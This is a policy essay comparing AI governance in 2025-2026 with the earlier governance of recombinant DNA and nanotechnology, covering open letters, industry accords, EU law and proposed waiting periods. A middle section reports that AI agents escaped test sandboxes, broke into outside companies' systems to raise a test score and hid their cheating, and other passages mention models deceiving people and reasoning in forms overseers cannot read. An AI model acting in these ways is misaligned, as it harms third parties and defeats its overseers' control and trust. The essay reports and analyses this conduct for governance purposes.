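In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. More than 50,000 people signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, they included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's models, were among the signers. Religious leaders and politicians signed too, but AI developers had no more reason to defer to them than chemists had to defer to Bill Joy.

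The next prominent warning came from employees of AI companies, who published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers that day, all from companies building advanced models. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording.

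The open letter's main request, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and that the signers disagree with one another.

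Only eleven biologists signed the 1974 letter, but they agreed to stop some of their own experiments immediately. The AI employees made no such commitment, so their letter restrained nobody. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is probably true.

Many of the signers who asked a government to develop ways of slowing AI down probably own shares in their employers and would lose money in a real slowdown. Like the biologists, they were warning against their own interests, though they gave up much less immediately. Advertising may explain some of the companies' talk about danger, since calling a product dangerously powerful also tells customers that it is powerful, but it is a poor explanation for this request.

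Some eminent researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity and doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy. Rapid progress since then has weakened arguments based on what models cannot do, but has done less to settle how quickly organizations will adopt them or how dangerous they will be.

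Others accept the danger but oppose slowing down. Senator Joni Ernst told the September hearing that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

In scientific standing, AI has moved from a position somewhat like Drexler's to one much closer to Berg's. Dissent is stronger than in 1975, when opponents of the Asilomar statement lost heavily, but nobody can dismiss the people warning about AI as outsiders.

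### The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

AI researchers of high scientific standing had already met once without producing a risk-governance institution. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and experts from other fields to Asilomar, a deliberate reference to the biologists' earlier meeting there. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants. One called for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems that rapidly improve or copy themselves, which was very close to the Foresight drafters' concern. Another asked developers to cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety.

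| Question | Foresight Guidelines | Asilomar AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who endorsed them? | One company, Zyvex | More than a thousand AI researchers, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI |
| Whom did they bind? | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who checked compliance? | Developers, who scored themselves | Nobody |
| What followed a breach? | Nothing | Nothing |

California's legislature endorsed the AI principles in 2018 but did not require companies to follow them. The principles were even weaker than the Foresight scorecards in one respect, because they included no list of practices for developers to check.

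The principles offer a partial test of scientific standing that the nanotechnology case could not. Eminent researchers warned about superintelligence when nobody could build it, and the result was a voluntary text, as it had been for assemblers. The warning about mirror organisms had more effect, but the American government already had a funding policy it could amend. Standing seems to help most when officials already have the means to act on a warning. By 2026, employees at the companies whose leaders had endorsed cooperation on safety were describing a race that no company could leave on its own.

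### The agents that left their tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of outside companies. Axios named Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Altman said it had forced the company to pause training its own models. Painter testified that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that the agents spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on the test.

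Anthropic then reviewed records of more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during tests (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). The review missed a batch of records. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a further break-in from January 2026, which Anthropic did not disclose until September.

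Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 21 break-ins. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a single break-in could do, as it did with escaped bacteria.

Officials reacted within days. By 23 July, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*), and House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, 51 House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic for explanations and called for hearings (Stanciuc 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

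In late September a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI for a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI said the suit had no merit. The same week, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The Senate subcommittee also held its hearing that week, which Altman declined to attend. The European Commission, which can fine AI companies, requested information in October. In early December it was still assessing the answers and might open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

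### A comparison with the accidents of 2014

These incidents resemble the American laboratory accidents of 2014. Both times, organizations that people expected to be careful lost control of something dangerous, with no reported injuries, and further searching turned up more cases. Both times, people also used the incidents to argue for measures that addressed a wider danger.

In September 2026 the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called the break-ins a "warning shot" and asked the companies to negotiate a framework for pacing development that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Slower development would not by itself have secured OpenAI's test environment, just as the 2014 pause in gain-of-function research did not improve how laboratories stored pathogens.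 But the AI incidents bear more directly on the case for slowing development. None of the 2014 accidents involved an enhanced virus, whereas the agents of 2026 were early versions of the technology people fear, and they did something their developers had not intended and tried to hide it. If a company cannot contain these agents, there is less reason to trust it with more capable ones.

The biggest difference is how governments could respond. In 2014 the White House paused research funding within about four months, but more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the main American result was a voluntary accord. AI has had the visible incidents that recombinant DNA and molecular nanotechnology did not, but it lacks the grant conditions and local committees that pathogen research already had in 2014.

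The public also depends heavily on the companies to report their own failures, as NIH depended on biologists to report theirs. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many incidents may never become public. If he is right, public incidents are a poor guide to how often agents escape, and a company that searches its records thoroughly may look worse than one that does not.

### Another grey goo?

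Someone who accepts all of this could still argue that AI catastrophe is another grey goo, a vivid story that draws attention to the wrong danger. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer who studied nanotechnology at university, partly supports this argument, though it discusses promises rather than disasters. It argues that the image of tiny machines attracted the public to nanotechnology in the 2000s, while the useful products, such as quantum dots for television screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, came from chemistry and materials science. After that image lost its appeal, the research continued under other names.

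The same picture of tiny machines led to the grey goo scenario, but the practical hazards of nanotechnology turned out to be things like inhaled nanotubes. Similarly, people may be wrong to picture AI as an artificial mind with plans of its own, and the real harm may come from fraud, lost jobs or faulty software.

According to the essay, AI is harder to separate from its public image because a chatbot is both the famous demonstration and the product on sale. The essay also expresses doubt that language models understand anything. That matters little for safety, since a program that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage whether or not it understands what it is doing.

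The usual reply to comparisons between AI and grey goo is that AI already exists. Nobody has observed a molecular assembler at work, but investigators could study what OpenAI's agents did, including their attempts at concealment. This evidence shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that the worst scenarios are accurate, because people can also have mistaken fears about a working technology.

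Recombinant DNA is therefore a better precedent for sceptics than grey goo. The technique worked and respected scientists warned about it, yet the danger turned out to be slight. AI developers can run tests, as the biologists did, but the results so far have been less reassuring. Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Reassuring results would also go out of date sooner, because companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, whereas the biologists' K-12 bacteria stayed much the same from year to year.

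### Rules for the wrong hazard

The Foresight drafters built their guidelines around free-living replicators, which their own colleagues later judged unnecessary. Early AI rules could also focus on the wrong risk. "Pacing the Frontier" is about automated research, but much of the harm might come from people misusing existing models. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, told the September hearing about an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Slowing the development of new models would not have protected a utility that still used default passwords.

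A rule can also depend on a feature of the technology that later disappears. Hobbhahn recommended preserving people's ability to inspect the reasoning that models write out as they work. But when Gallego asked him how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly interpret, he answered, "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in a form they did not fully understand. A safety rule that companies satisfy by reading this text could become useless even while they comply with it.

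One protection is to choose measures that would be useful even if the main fear proved mistaken. Grace found that few of the biologists' precautions met this standard, apart from better laboratory safety. For AI, secure test environments and independent evaluations meet it, since they would help against careless testing today and more capable systems later. Incident reports would help rule-makers notice if they had chosen the wrong hazard. Unlike the Foresight drafters, people who write rules for AI can compare their rules with what agents have done, if companies disclose it.

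## Who could make AI safety rules stick

NIH could make biologists follow its rules because it paid for most of their research. Nobody has similar leverage over the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, because they raise money from investors and earn it from customers. Losing a research grant would have little effect on companies of their size. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding and that Anthropic had described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

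The industry is small enough to regulate. Six companies signed the White House's AI accord that month, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. But the developers are close rivals. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and China is seldom more than six to twelve months behind them. A company with a three-month lead would lose it by stopping alone for 90 days.

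### Where the biological precedent fails

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the research organization RAND, compared AI with genetic engineering, nuclear technology, the internet and encryption, and found no perfect match. Vermeer thought nuclear governance might be a useful model if AI stays expensive and depends on hardware that inspectors can track. If AI becomes cheap to build but remains dangerous, genetic engineering might be a better model, though the biologists' experience would still be a poor guide in several respects.

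Genetic engineers nearly always work with something physical, such as a cell culture or a patient, and strict laws govern how they do so. An AI model is a file of numbers. A company can lock up the file, but an agent running on the company's own machines can still break into other people's computers through the internet. AI containment therefore has to limit which outside systems the model can reach, in addition to restricting who has access to the model.

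Biologists could also choose bacteria that survived poorly outside the laboratory, but a model's weights have no such weakness. A thief who gets the file can copy it perfectly and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any rule that depends on stopping the spread of software or weights, citing the history of encryption software. The US government treated it as a munition for about two decades, but determined users abroad obtained strong encryption anyway, and American companies lost sales. The deliberately weakened versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

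Competition was weaker in 1974, when no company had a recombinant DNA product to delay. A 2015 call by scientists to halt the editing of human DNA that children would inherit was less successful. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. His work violated Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. By then the field was larger than in 1974, commercial interests were stronger, and scientists disagreed about ethics as well as safety.

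Governments also want AI for themselves. One working group at the Asilomar meeting warned about weapons, so Vermeer overstates the case in saying that the genetic engineering of that period had no military use. But the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and an international ban came into force a month after the meeting. Governments have made no such promise about military AI, and a government that expects an advantage from it has a reason to exempt its own suppliers from any slowdown.

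Vermeer concluded that a moratorium on AI research would probably fail without agreement on the risks. He noted that even many signatories ignored the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. He thought a shocking incident might change the outcome, and the 2026 break-ins by AI agents partly tested that idea. Several chief executives endorsed slower development that September, but nobody imposed a halt.

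### Substitutes for a funder

Control over computing power is probably the best way to enforce AI safety rules. Training a frontier model takes many specialized chips, which few companies can make. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Several treat chips much like the uranium and plutonium in a bomb, as an input that governments can track and withhold. A government could forbid chip makers and data centres to supply large amounts of computing power to developers that fail a safety review. In 1974 a supplier of restriction enzymes tried something similar on a tiny scale with its printed notice to buyers.

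The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, but mainly to preserve its lead, and these controls set no safety conditions for American developers. Controlling chips would become less effective if developers learned to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Countries left out of the arrangement might also see it as a plan to keep them behind. Hatz reports that the Soviet Union saw the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy the same way.

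Government purchasing offers less leverage. Vermeer describes how the US government funded early work on the internet and became one of its first important customers, which gave it influence when there were few other buyers. AI companies now have many other customers. Purchasing rules would also suit finished products better than training runs, and a government that wants powerful tools may prefer fewer limits.

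Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar" and still an adviser, wants product liability rather than government approval to discipline AI companies. The European Union's new strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

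Liability works well for harms a company can afford to pay for, but a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, or 2 per cent of that. Compulsory insurance of the kind Bill Joy proposed for nanotechnology would face the same limit. AI companies, unlike the assembler companies of 2000, have risks to insure, but an insurer can price repeated break-ins much more easily than a catastrophe that has never happened.

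Control over market access is the form of leverage most like NIH's grants, because companies continually need that access. Joseph Califano used it in the 1970s when he tied drug approvals to the NIH Guidelines, and the European Union now uses it for AI.

### Safety levels borrowed from laboratories

The companies began by writing their own rules. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy with "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Those levels run from 1 to 4 and descend partly from NIH's P1 to P4. The policy required tighter security and stronger safeguards against misuse for more dangerous models. Level 3, for example, covered models that might substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. In May 2025 the company applied level 3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed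 them.

The borrowing was sensible but incomplete. A biologist could usually look up an organism's level before starting an experiment, but a developer mostly learns what a model can do by training it. NIH could also set a maximum survival rate for weakened bacteria, while nobody can yet give a comparable figure for how often a model's safeguards will fail.

The bigger difference was that biologists answered to NIH and a local committee, whereas Anthropic wrote its own safety levels, tested its own models against them and could change the policy. It had promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

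That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so its promise probably always depended on others following. Some did, up to a point. OpenAI published a similar framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind did so five months after that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so they have some leverage. But imitation can also weaken rules. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

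California has made such frameworks partly enforceable. A 2025 state law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. But each company writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Penalties are at most $1 million per violation, which is one-millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company.

### The White House accord

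On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeps them from getting into other systems.
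- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the January date, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that they have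 no deadline for finishing.

Internal safety teams help only if someone acts on their warnings. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have helped, so the fourth layer addresses a weakness. But the companies choose their own auditors, and neither the auditors nor the government gained any power to stop a training run.

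Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the threat of legislation is weak because the vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Biologists faced a stronger threat in 1977, when the administration had already sent Congress a bill to regulate their research.

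### European law and government testers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

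The Act is weakest on research, the area where NIH had the most control. It mainly governs products, over which NIH had little say. It exempts military uses and some research and testing before release, and some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover the agents' break-ins, which happened during tests. If a model helped build its own successor, it might do so inside a company, long before anyone offered it for sale. If the Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, it will become clearer how much authority it has over development.

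Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have expertise but little power. They test frontier models for dangerous abilities, generally by agreement with the developers. An American executive order of June 2026 kept to this voluntary approach and directed federal agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in voluntary collaboration with industry, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee could not punish anyone either, but it mattered because NIH turned its advice into conditions for grants. A government could likewise make an institute's test results a condition for selling a model.

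| Test | Anthropic's own framework | White House accord | EU AI Act | Security institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable body | Yes, the company | Yes, a federal task force | Yes, the European Commission | Yes |
| Rules that bind someone | Only while the company chooses, apart from state law | No | Yes, developers that sell in Europe | No |
| An outside lever | Weak: state penalties and reputation | None beyond publicity and possible legislation | Fines and loss of the market | None of their own |
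| A known procedure for revision | Yes, but the company controls it | Regular meetings, no set procedure | Yes, through EU legislation | For their tests only |
| Survival without the founders | The pause promise lasted under three years | Too early to tell | Likely, since it is a statute | Both survived a change of government |

Only the AI Act passes the first four tests for a risk-governance institution. It will probably pass the fifth, although its powers over frontier models are only four months old. The accord resembles the Foresight Guidelines more than the NIH Guidelines, with the important difference that its signatories build the technology.

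### Amodei's waiting period

At the end of November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) summarizes its five parts:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- Government or licensed outside testers would examine models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
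- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors work inside banks.
- A company would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- A model that crossed certain thresholds of ability could not proceed without matching gains in safety and security.

This would go well beyond the accord. It would also go beyond the NIH system in one respect, because that system relied on institutions to report their own violations. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

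Anthropic adopted a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work can continue. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could get longer. But Anthropic calls these steps experiments, so it can drop them as it dropped its promise to pause.

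Some critics think the plan is far too timid. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he should stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that his own figure of 50 should have been 85.

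Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI begins to improve itself, it would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level of ability. A 14-day wait per generation would add at most 84 days, while the proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days. The real delay would be shorter because people and older models could keep working during the waits.

The longer wait of 12 to 18 months is more useful for safety, but it could use up American companies' whole lead over China if they are only six to twelve months ahead. This is presumably why Amodei pairs the plan with tighter export controls and talks with China. People who think Chinese developers would be more reckless will want a short wait, while people who think nobody can yet build such systems safely will care less about who is ahead.

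The speed of AI development also makes safety rules hard to write. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. NIH's first rules were slow to change partly because they had no revision procedure. Fixed thresholds in a statute could be out of date before the first inspection, so Congress would need to include a quick way to change them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

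Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, a term for rules that serve the companies they should restrain, often by keeping competitors out. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

The charge is plausible because a company that already employs many safety researchers can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer. Amodei would exempt companies far from the frontier, but the rules would reach a challenger just as it became a serious competitor. Sacks also objects to regulation in general, and wrote in May that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America".

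The charge of regulatory capture fits the waiting period less well. The wait would apply when a company had a significantly more capable model, so it would hold back the leader most and give followers time to catch up. Amodei complained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people had long accused Anthropic of seeking capture when it argued for regulation. His company may still gain from rules that make customers trust AI. Sellers of synthetic DNA likewise stand to gain from a screening law, and screening can still be useful.

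Sacks also replied in September that companies need nobody's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic's six-week delay shows he is right about small steps, but its retreat in February suggests that companies will not take large ones alone. A joint slowdown could break competition law, and *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a commentary in The Patriot Post, accused the companies of wanting that law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Companies therefore have no good way to slow down much. Legislation would at least let a government, rather than a group of competitors, set the pace.

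Science for the People, which criticized the Asilomar biologists, feared that experts who wrote their own rules would make them too weak, whereas Sacks fears that companies will help write rules that are too strict for everyone else. Both suspected insiders of choosing rules that suited them, and the biologists did have something to gain, since they wanted to resume their experiments.

If regulatory capture means letting an industry write its own rules, the accusation fits the accord better than Amodei's plan. The accord lets companies set their own standards and hire their own auditors, yet Sacks praised them for "accepting responsibility". Outsiders could stop Anthropic from training a model under Amodei's plan.

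NIH partly answered its critics in 1978, when it opened the revisions of its rules to public debate. The American government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models was still confidential in September 2026, when *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. Until the government publishes such rules, outsiders cannot check whom they favour.
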